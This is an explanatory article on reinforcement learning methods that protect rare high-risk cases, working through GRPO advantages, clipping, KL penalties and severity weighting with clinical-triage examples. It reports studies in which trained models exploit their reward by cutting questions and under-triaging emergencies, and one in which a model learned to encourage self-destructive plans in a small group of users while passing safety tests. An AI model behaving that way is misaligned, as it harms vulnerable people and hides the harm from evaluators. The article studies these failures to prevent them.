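# Safety-weighted policy optimisation for high-stakes outputs

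## What is safety-weighted policy optimisation?

Safety-weighted policy optimisation is a descriptive name for a family of reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts towards the outputs that scored well. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, while these methods add extra protection against errors on rare inputs where a wrong output could do severe harm. No standard algorithm has this name. The individual methods have their own names and differ considerably in where they intervene.

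Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on critical cases falls. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patient messages by urgency. Twenty are critical cases, where a wrong output could cause severe harm, and the other 980 are ordinary. Training raises accuracy on the ordinary cases from 80% to 85% but lowers it on the critical ones from 70% to 40%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
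| Errors on 980 ordinary cases | 196 | 147 |
| Errors on 20 critical cases | 6 | 12 |
| Average accuracy | 79.8% | 84.1% |
| Total cost, if a critical miss costs 50 ordinary errors | 496 | 747 |

Average accuracy rises by 4.3 points, but the number of missed critical cases doubles. Whether the training helped depends on the severity weight, which makes errors count for more when their consequences are worse. At a weight of 50, the weighted error total rises by half. Removing 49 ordinary errors would make up for the six extra misses only if each miss counted for less than about eight ordinary errors, which is too low a weight for sending home someone with a heart attack.

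These figures are invented. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, report a similar pattern in a four-billion-parameter model that questioned simulated patients, though their held-out test set for diagnosis contained only two high-risk cases. Much of the recent evidence in this area also comes from small models tested on medical tasks with few critical cases.

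An output filter cannot catch some dangerous errors, so the model has to learn to avoid them in training. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an agent that practised on simulated patients and then faced adversarial ones. Its remaining failures were mainly missed red flags and under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. Some were omissions, such as never asking the question that would have uncovered a concealed crisis. The resulting text contains nothing overtly harmful for a filter to detect.

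### Policy, reward and expected reward

The policy is the model being trained, which gives each possible output a probability for a given input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, explains that for a language model the input is a prompt and the output, or "action", is usually the whole completion, even though the model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a message that describes chest pain spreading to the left arm, a policy might answer "go to the emergency department now" with probability 0.3 and give some less urgent advice with probability 0.7.

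The reward is a single number that scores an output. It can come from a comparison with a known answer, from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Reducing a judgement to one number loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that two outputs can satisfy different criteria and still receive the same total. For example, an answer with the right referral but a muddled explanation can receive the same score as one with a clear explanation but no referral.

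Ordinary training maximises the expected reward, the average over prompts $x$ from the training data $D$ and over outputs $y$ from the policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right]$$

With a reward of 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, expected reward is simply accuracy, and the 1,000-case example becomes

$$J = 0.98 \, J_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.02 \, J_{\text{critical}}$$

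A one-point gain on ordinary cases offsets a 49-point loss on critical ones. In the example, the five-point gain adds 4.9 points to the average and the thirty-point loss subtracts 0.6. An optimiser that makes this trade is correctly maximising the average, which doesn't account for severity unless someone adds it to the reward or changes the formula.

### Advantage, and how GRPO computes it

A raw reward is a poor guide to how the policy should change, because a reward of 0.6 is high for a prompt where outputs usually earn 0.2 but low for one where they usually earn 0.9. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an output scored than a baseline. According to Lambert, a positive advantage makes the output more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leads to no update.

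Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Many train a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics questions, does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

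Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, while groups of eight are common in later work.

Suppose the policy answers the chest-pain message eight times. Two outputs send the patient to the emergency department and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong output gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update strongly raises the probability of the two right outputs and weakly lowers that of the six wrong ones. Other splits of the group give the following values.

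| Right outputs out of 8 | Advantage of each right output | Advantage of each wrong output | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the patterns behind these numbers. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so right and wrong outputs carry equal total weight. If a share $p$ of the group's $G$ outputs is right, the absolute advantages sum to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks when half the outputs are right.

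The zero rows matter most for critical cases. If all eight outputs are wrong, all eight advantages are zero, and the group does nothing to train the policy away from a dangerous answer. A policy that sends a critical patient to the emergency department only 5% of the time will produce an all-wrong group about two times in three (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66). *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical safety filters, addresses this in its training recipe. When every output in a group gets the same score, and that score is below the maximum, the recipe replaces one output with a reference answer that gets the maximum score.

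GRPO advantages are also purely relative. Suppose none of the eight outputs sends the patient to the emergency department, but one recommends an appointment later in the week and receives partial credit of 0.2, while the rest receive 0. That output's advantage is 2.65, the same as a fully correct output would have received in its place, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. *MedGuardBench* instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a small gap in reward stays small relative to a large one elsewhere in the batch.

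Another option, known as Dr. GRPO, is to drop the division altogether. Lambert notes that prompts on which only a few outputs succeed then count for less. The table's figures imply that a group with one right output in eight carries 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. The choice of divisor therefore matters for a critical case that the policy nearly always gets wrong, because the one good output in the group is the most useful output in the batch.

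### Clipping and the KL penalty

Advantages set the direction of an update. Two further devices hold back its size.

Clipping comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO takes several training steps on the same batch of outputs, and with each step the policy moves further from the version that produced them. The algorithm tracks this through the probability ratio $\rho$, the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. The quantity to maximise is

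$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, typically 0.2, and clip holds $\rho$ between the two limits. Take an action that had probability 0.10 when sampled. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops improving once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the scheme one-sided: when the policy moves the wrong way, say towards an output with negative advantage, the penalty applies in full.

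Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the policy update on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no restraint, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. Limiting the update can therefore prevent training from ruining the policy. But clipping "is not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee" (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). It removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not bound the ratio, which can still drift as training on other outputs changes the same parameters.

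GRPO usually clips each token separately, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability ratio leaves the permitted range in the rewarded direction. Lambert observes that this can stop a model from learning to produce rare but important tokens more reliably. For example, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears for that batch.

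Clipping also starts afresh with every batch. Ten rounds that each raise a probability by a fifth multiply it by more than six. To restrain the total movement, many training runs add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from a reference policy, which is a frozen earlier version of the model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\right]$$

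The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two versions agree and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price: a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04 and put the term straight into the GRPO objective, which for one group reads, leaving out the split into tokens,

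$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon) A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "GRPO" in a paper's method section whether anything keeps the policy close to its starting point.

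### Two meanings of "conservative"

Writers on this subject use "conservative" in two senses, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions about safety. A conservative update is a training step that changes the model little. The word has this sense in conservative policy iteration, the 2002 method to which Schulman and colleagues trace their objective. Murphy and Saenz instead use it for cautious behaviour when they write of a "broadly conservative action" by the clinical agent. Cautious behaviour means outputs that escalate, ask, hedge or abstain when an error would be serious.

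In the 1,000-case example, a smaller update would probably have preserved more of the model's initial 70% accuracy on critical cases. When the starting model is already wrong, however, a smaller update can preserve its errors.

The earlier policy, which sends the chest-pain patient to the emergency department with probability 0.3, can serve as the reference. The right output gets a reward of 1 and every other output gets 0, and training finds the exact maximum of reward minus KL penalty for this one prompt. The trained policy then gives the right output practically every time with $\beta$ at 0.04, 54% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 34% of the time with $\beta$ at 5, barely above the original 30%. The most conservative update therefore leaves about two in three such patients without the emergency referral they need, even though the reward is correct.

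Formal safety guarantees for controlled updates also require a safe starting policy. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) adjust each update so that the new policy stays inside a region that tests have shown to be safe. They prove that, starting "from any safe initialization", every intermediate policy remains safe if a feasible adjustment exists at each step. The proof does not cover a model that already under-triages, because that model is unsafe at the start.

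A large update may also make a reckless model cautious, and small updates will preserve the behaviour of a model that sends everyone with a cold to hospital. Cautious behaviour doesn't guarantee good results on critical cases either. Murphy and Saenz warn that an agent can improve its average reward by settling on a broadly cautious action that does well enough on common cases, while becoming less reliable on rare, high-risk ones.

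### Where the protection can enter

A designer who wants to protect critical cases has several places to do it.

- The reward can charge more for a dangerous error than for a harmless one.
- The objective can swap the average over all outcomes for an average over the worst ones, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), as Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, do to reduce toxic text.
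- A constraint can cap the harm that training may accept in exchange for reward, although Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, identify a flaw in caps on expected harm that they call "safety compensation".
- The update can stay within limits chosen for safety, as in *SafeAdapt* (2026), which confines the parameters to a region where the policy's most probable action in every listed safety-critical state is a safe one.
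- A confidence reward can make a confident error cost more than a hesitant one, which pushes the model towards calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right.

Some methods don't fit neatly into any of these places. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes Inverse Frequency Policy Optimization, which leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the advantages within each group, enlarging those of rarely sampled types of action and shrinking those of common ones. That would help with the chest-pain message, where the emergency referral is the rare answer. It would help less in a critical case where the policy already usually picks the right action and the dangerous answer is rare. The method would then enlarge the dangerous answer's negative advantage, which pushes the policy away from that answer more strongly when it appears in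 the group but has no effect when it doesn't.

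## Does ordinary reinforcement learning make rare critical cases worse?

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make rare critical cases worse, although the direct evidence is thin and mixed. The most detailed test comes from Murphy and Saenz, who trained a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, with GRPO and scored its results on high-risk patients separately from the rest. In two of their three tasks, the average score rose while results on high-risk patients got worse. In the third, the model did better on high-risk patients, but the reasons are not reassuring.

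### Three simulated clinical tasks

In each task, the model plays a clinical agent that starts with an incomplete case. At every turn it either asks about one finding or commits to an action, which ends the dialogue. A simulator answers each question by reporting whether the finding is present.

| Task | What the agent decides | Findings it can ask about | Possible actions | High-risk cases among 60 test cases |
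|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill triage | Whether to renew a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Diagnostics | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Titration | How strongly to treat a patient with blood thinners | 6 | 3 | 6 (high clot risk) |

The reward is the utility of the final action minus a small charge for each question:

$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

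Here $\mu$ is the patient's hidden condition, $a$ is the action, $n$ is the number of questions, and $U$ is a table of utilities that Murphy and Saenz wrote by hand. An action with a utility of 0.90 receives a reward of 0.81 if it is taken after three questions.

The researchers wrote the simulator, so they could compute the best possible policy exactly. This "oracle" computes how each possible answer would change the best action, and it stops when no remaining question is worth the penalty for asking it. In diagnostics it asks 3.9 questions on average and beats the best fixed action by 0.161, so the task rewards careful questioning.

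Training used 300 generated cases, with eight dialogues per case and a KL penalty of 0.02. Testing used 60 new cases, with twelve dialogues per case. "Value" below is the average reward. "Support" is the share of cases in which at least one of the twelve dialogues came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward, so it reflects the model's best attempts more than its typical ones.

| Diagnostics | Before training | Outcome-only GRPO | Credit for informative questions | Separate asking and deciding, best checkpoint | Separate asking and deciding, final |
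|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 0.251 | 0.285 | 0.313 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| High-risk value | 0.160 | 0.098 | 0.157 | 0.248 | 0.158 |
| High-risk support | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Moderate-risk support | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Outcome-only GRPO trains only on the reward above. On average over three training runs, it raised overall value from 0.251 to 0.285 and lowered high-risk value from 0.160 to 0.098.

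The high-risk figures rest on two patients, so support in a single run can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The drop from 0.50 to 0.33 means that in one of the three runs, the trained model could no longer handle the one patient the original model could. Murphy and Saenz call the collapse "an illustrative failure rather than a precise estimate", which seems right. The diagnostics result alone would not justify a general claim about reinforcement learning.

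Refill triage gives some further support, with seven high-risk cases but only one training run. The model first learned to imitate example dialogues through supervised fine-tuning, which made it careful. It asked 2.8 questions per case and reached a high-risk value of 0.195. GRPO then raised overall value from 0.318 to 0.431, but it cut questions to 1.3 per case and high-risk value to 0.032. Before any fine-tuning, the model's high-risk value on the same patients was 0.151.

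In titration, by contrast, the value for patients at high risk of clots rose from 0.396 to 0.627, even though the number of questions halved. Murphy and Saenz classify this as an exploit, because the model had settled on aggressive treatment after very little questioning. Aggressive treatment suits a patient who is likely to form clots but would be dangerous for one who is likely to bleed. Whether a shortcut hurts a critical group therefore depends partly on whether the model's default action happens to be the one that group needs.

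### Why the model stopped asking

More than half of the overall gain in diagnostics came from asking fewer questions. The model asked about 0.7 fewer per case, which contributed 0.02 of the total 0.034 gain in reward. Reward fell by 0.062 per high-risk patient, but only two of the 60 patients were high-risk, so this lowered the average by only 0.002.

For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the oracle asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and earns 0.83. In six of twelve dialogues, the model from one outcome-only run took the shortcut of asking one question and admitting the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. Admission is an intermediate action that does well enough on common cases.

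Training favours behaviour that scores badly on this patient, probably because every case starts with the decisive findings hidden, so at the first turn an emergency looks much like a milder case with the same complaint. What the model learns from common patients about when to stop asking questions then carries over to the rare ones.

GRPO can put more pressure on the model to ask fewer questions than the penalty of 0.03 per question suggests. Suppose all eight dialogues for a mild patient end in the same correct action, four after one question and four after two. The rewards differ by only 0.03, but standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the shorter dialogues get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. These are the same advantages GRPO would assign if half the group had been right and half wrong.

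Outcome-only training also assigns a single advantage estimate to the whole dialogue. If a dialogue with four questions goes well, the update favours all four equally, including any that made no difference. The update can also favour stopping after one question, if a dialogue that did so happens to end well.

### Credit for questions that reduce uncertainty

The first remedy that Murphy and Saenz tried was to pay the model for learning something about the patient. They measure uncertainty with entropy, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, where the sum runs over the possible hidden conditions and $p$ is the probability of each given the findings so far. Entropy is zero when one condition is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The credit for the question at turn $t$ is the drop in entropy that its answer brings:

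$$\Phi_t = H\big(p(\mu \mid \text{revealed}_{t-1})\big) - H\big(p(\mu \mid \text{revealed}_t)\big)$$

The training reward then becomes

$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu,a) - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t \Phi_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much information is worth. A repeated question earns nothing because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The credit applies only during training, and testing uses the original reward, so a model can't score well in the test just by collecting credit.

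In an invented example, a patient has a 40% chance of a benign condition, a 55% chance of a moderate one and a 5% chance of an emergency, giving an entropy of 0.85. The first answer is alarming and shifts the chances to 10%, 60% and 30%. The agent has learned something important, but entropy rises to 0.90, so the credit for that question is slightly negative. If further questions bring the chance of an emergency to 90%, with 8% for moderate and 2% for benign, entropy falls to 0.38 and the total credit is 0.47. At the setting for diagnostics, $\lambda = 0.2$, that adds 0.09 to the reward, which offsets most of the 0.12 penalty for asking four questions. The formula therefore gives positive credit to an agent that follows up an alarming finding in this way, and slightly negative credit to one that stops after uncovering it.

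In diagnostics, the credit raised overall value to 0.313, compared with 0.285 for outcome-only training, though the ranges across the three runs overlap. The clearest improvement was among the 35 moderate-risk cases, where support rose from 0.38 to 0.67. High-risk value returned to 0.157, no better than before training. The model still asked too few questions, averaging 2.1 overall and between 1.1 and 1.5 for high-risk patients, who need the most investigation. In refill triage, the credit delayed the decline in high-risk value but did not prevent it. The value was 0.205 at an early checkpoint, compared with −0.007 for outcome-only training at the same stage, but it ended at 0.043.

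The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the task. In titration, a useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33, so $\lambda$ must reach roughly 0.09 before the credit offsets the penalty of 0.03. The results closely matched this estimate.

| Titration | Questions per case | Overall value | High-clot value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.8 | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| No credit | 1.4 | −0.012 | 0.627 |
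| $\lambda$ = 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| $\lambda$ = 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 | 0.446 |

At 0.1, the model asked about as many questions as the oracle, which averages 2.8, but this did not increase its reward. Even perfect questioning gains only 0.075 over the best fixed action in this task.

### Training the asking and the deciding separately

Murphy and Saenz also tried splitting each dialogue into two phases, with separate updates to the same network. In the exploring phase, the agent can only ask questions, and it is rewarded for gathering findings from which the hidden condition can be recovered. In the deciding phase, the agent sees only those findings and receives the utility of the action it picks. With this split, the penalty for each question no longer competes with the reward for the decision.

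This produced the best high-risk result in diagnostics, with a value of 0.248 and support on both patients. It also led the agent to ask more questions, 4.4 per case, and much of the extra questioning fell on people who were not very ill. Support on benign cases dropped from 0.48 to 0.04, because the agent kept investigating when it should have stopped.

Even this result is weaker than it looks, because it comes from one training run and Murphy and Saenz chose the checkpoint by looking at the test cases. Twenty training steps later, high-risk value had fallen back to 0.158, roughly where it was before training, but the over-investigation continued, with the number of questions rising to 5.0.

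### Gaps that supervised training leaves behind

Many developers use supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. To test whether the second stage can fix gaps left by the first, Murphy and Saenz built a supervised dataset for diagnostics with too few emergencies in it.

When they removed every high-risk example, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled dialogue, so GRPO had no instances of that choice to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its dialogues, which gave GRPO some to reinforce. They then applied both remedies to this second model and tested it on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk.

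| | After biased supervised training | Plus credit for informative questions | Plus separate asking and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 0.337 | 0.236 | 0.292 |
| High-risk value | −0.285 | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| High-risk support | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Benign support | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Questions per case | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Murphy and Saenz conclude that reinforcement learning did not reliably close the gap, which is a fair description of the support figures. Before reinforcement learning, the model could produce a near-perfect dialogue for all 14 high-risk patients, given twelve attempts. Afterwards, it could do so for two patients with one method and five with the other.

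But the average reward on those patients rose from −0.285 to just above zero. A typical high-risk dialogue became less harmful, while the excellent ones nearly disappeared. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst decisions could reasonably call that a partial improvement, although overall value fell and the handling of benign cases became much worse.

Work outside medicine suggests how often missing behaviour blocks learning. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports results for GRPO on reasoning questions, with a group of 16 answers per question. Every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end, and such groups contribute nothing to the update. The clinical reward is graded, so a group without the right action can still produce an update, but it favours the best of the wrong actions. This fits the drift towards easier neighbouring strategies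 that Murphy and Saenz observed.

### Does training on mathematics weaken safety guardrails?

Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer, as it can for mathematics or code. They found that this training need not make a model more willing to go along with harmful requests.

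The theory treats each output as following one of several reasoning paths $r$. Each path has a probability of success $g(r)$ and a probability of being safe $s(r)$. The policy that exactly maximises reward minus KL penalty multiplies each path's original probability by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The change in safety is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

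Training makes successful paths more common. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to succeed, the covariance between safety and success is zero and safety does not change. If unsafe paths succeed more often, safety falls.

This result depends on the independence condition. For cases where the condition fails, Cho and colleagues also prove that the change in safety can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. This limit is often too loose to help. If half of a model's paths already succeed and training concentrates all probability on those, the limit is 1, the largest change possible on a 0-to-1 scale. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models they trained and 0.001 for the 32-billion one, and at such values the theoretical optimum does concentrate almost entirely on the most successful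 paths.

Another gap between the theory and a real network is that the proof in Cho and colleagues' appendix finds the best policy for each prompt separately. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its answers to unrelated requests even when the reward does not score them. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

The study compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training, using 1,418 prompts from five test sets that cover hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other harmful requests. Two automatic judges scored the answers. Pooled across models and test sets, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

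The pooled figure hides a split, however. These are the rates of harmful answers on the largest test set, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (GRPO) | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (REINFORCE++, another algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
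| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code (GRPO) | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics (GRPO) | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics (GRPO) | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Both improvements come from the only starting model that was initially very unsafe. The other four rates rose, mostly by amounts that could be noise. The exception is the largest and initially safest model, whose rate rose by more than half, well beyond the standard errors. Its rate hardly changed on the four smaller test sets, so its safety did not collapse across the board, but the increase is still some evidence against the claim that guardrails stay intact. Averaging over models makes this increase easy to miss.

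The models trained with supervised fine-tuning became less safe, but they also changed far more than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so the two methods are hard to compare directly. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, only from 81.6% to 82.2%, while OpenThinker, one of the supervised models, reached 93.2%. On the harder AIME24 problems, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 16.7% with reinforcement learning and to 60.0% for OpenThinker. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same gain in mathematics.

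### Harmful requests and missed emergencies

The two studies are compatible because they measure different failures. Cho and colleagues check whether a model trained on mathematics still avoids harmful answers when asked for them. Murphy and Saenz check whether a model trained on triage still recognises the rare patient who needs emergency care. A harmfulness judge would not flag a dialogue in which the model asks one polite question and admits the patient.

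Solving equations has little to do with answering hateful requests, so the independence condition is at least plausible there. In triage, however, rewarding the model for asking fewer questions directly discourages the behaviour that keeps high-risk patients safe, so the theory gives no reason to expect the model to stay safe.

A stronger KL penalty is not an obvious explanation for the difference. Murphy and Saenz used a coefficient 20 to 200 times larger than those of Cho and colleagues, and high-risk performance fell anyway. (The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, since the rewards have different scales.)

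### Other evidence on subgroups

An older experiment gives the clearest example of harm concentrated in a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using KTO rather than GRPO. In a therapy setting, 2% of the users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged self-destructive plans. The model learned to recognise those users from their described traits and encouraged their plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and flattery did not change.

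The cause was different from the one in triage, since here the model was rewarded for causing harm. Adding a severity weight to such a reward would not help if the ratings were wrong. But the experiment shows that an aggregate safety score can stay flat while a model becomes dangerous to one user in fifty. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, and found that it did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on safety tests.

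*EQPO* (2025) compares GRPO on clinical reasoning with a version that adaptively reweights groups in the data. The performance gap between groups was larger under standard GRPO, and the difference between the two methods grew during training. The paper infers that GRPO "increasingly favors majority groups over time". This fits the worry about averages, though a minority group is not the same thing as a set of critical cases. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison on mathematics. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of problems was 33.9% under standard GRPO and 39.6% when training gave hard groups more weight. This shows that the worst group could improve, but not that standard GRPO had made it worse than before training.

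Gains can also fail to carry over to new settings. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), GRPO raised a small model's score on a familiar chest X-ray test from 0.282 to 0.346, but the improvement did not seem to transfer to hospitals that label their images differently. This failure involved unfamiliar data rather than rare emergencies, but a hospital relying on the higher score would be misled in much the same way.

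The clearest counterexample comes from medication safety. In *MedGuardBench*, the model trained with GRPO caught a larger share of unsafe cases than the alternatives tested, on drugs that had not appeared in training. However, the designers had weighted its reward by hand towards naming the specific risk, such as a penicillin allergy that makes a related antibiotic dangerous, rather than rewarding only the right verdict. GRPO was therefore improving the ability that protects the patient.

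## Is it enough to penalise dangerous errors more heavily?

A heavier penalty is not enough by itself. Under GRPO it can have no effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and this can cancel the penalty before the update. Designers can avoid this by applying the weight later in the calculation or by training on critical cases more often. Neither change helps with a case that the model never gets right.

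### Three places for a severity weight

Suppose a designer wants errors on a critical case to count $w$ times as much. The weight can go in any of three places:

- **Reward:** multiply the rewards on that case by $w$, or charge more for the dangerous error alone.
- **Advantage:** compute the advantages as usual, then multiply them by $w$.
- **Sampling:** leave both unchanged and draw the case $w$ times as often.

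Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying the rewards gives the same update as multiplying the advantages, and sampling a prompt more often gives the same emphasis on average. Standard GRPO does divide by it, so multiplying the rewards is no longer equivalent to multiplying the advantages.

### How GRPO cancels the weight

If every reward in a group is $w$ times larger, the mean and the standard deviation are $w$ times larger too:

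$$A_i' = \frac{w r_i - w\,\text{mean}(r)}{w\,\text{std}(r)} = A_i$$

A severity weight of 50 on the chest-pain message therefore changes nothing.

Charging more for the dangerous error alone also fails when there are only two possible rewards. Let a right output earn $a$ and a dangerous one earn $b$, with $K$ right outputs in a group of $G$. The mean is $b + K(a-b)/G$ and the standard deviation is $(a-b)\sqrt{K(G-K)}/G$, so the gap $a-b$ cancels:

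$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-K}{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{dangerous}} = -\sqrt{\frac{K}{G-K}}$$

In a proof in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) derive that when two of eight outputs are right and the other six make the dangerous error, the right outputs get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether the error earns 0, −1 or −1,000.

The size of the penalty starts to matter when a group contains a third reward level. Suppose two of the eight outputs recommend that the chest-pain patient go to the emergency department (reward 1), five recommend a same-day appointment (reward 0), and one recommends staying at home (reward $-c$).

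| Penalty $c$ | Emergency department | Same-day appointment | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −2.63 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −2.64 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 more than triples the push against the dangerous answer. Raising it from 10 to 50 adds almost nothing, because no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.65. Meanwhile the mediocre answer goes from discouraged to encouraged, and at 50 it gets nearly as much encouragement as the right one. A very heavy penalty thus trains the model to avoid one answer while making the choice among the others almost irrelevant. (A reward for abstaining also adds a third level, which is one reason to offer it.)

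Changing the divisor preserves the weight. Dr. GRPO keeps it in full. The batch-wide divisor in *MedGuardBench* also preserves it, but the large rewards on a heavily weighted case raise that divisor and so shrink every other case's advantages.

No choice of divisor helps when all eight outputs make the same dangerous error, because every advantage is then zero however large the penalty.

### Weighting the advantage or the sampling

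A weight applied after normalisation can't cancel. If 2% of cases are critical and their advantages count tenfold, their share of the total weight becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 10}{0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

It would take a weight of 49 to give critical and ordinary cases equal shares.

This calculation optimistically assumes that critical groups carry as much advantage as ordinary ones before the weighting. If two-thirds of the critical groups contain only wrong outputs, as with the earlier policy that was right 5% of the time, the share is about 6% rather than 17%. Clipping also limits the effect of the weighting when training takes several steps on one batch, because a larger advantage can bring a token's probability to the edge of the permitted range sooner but doesn't widen the range.

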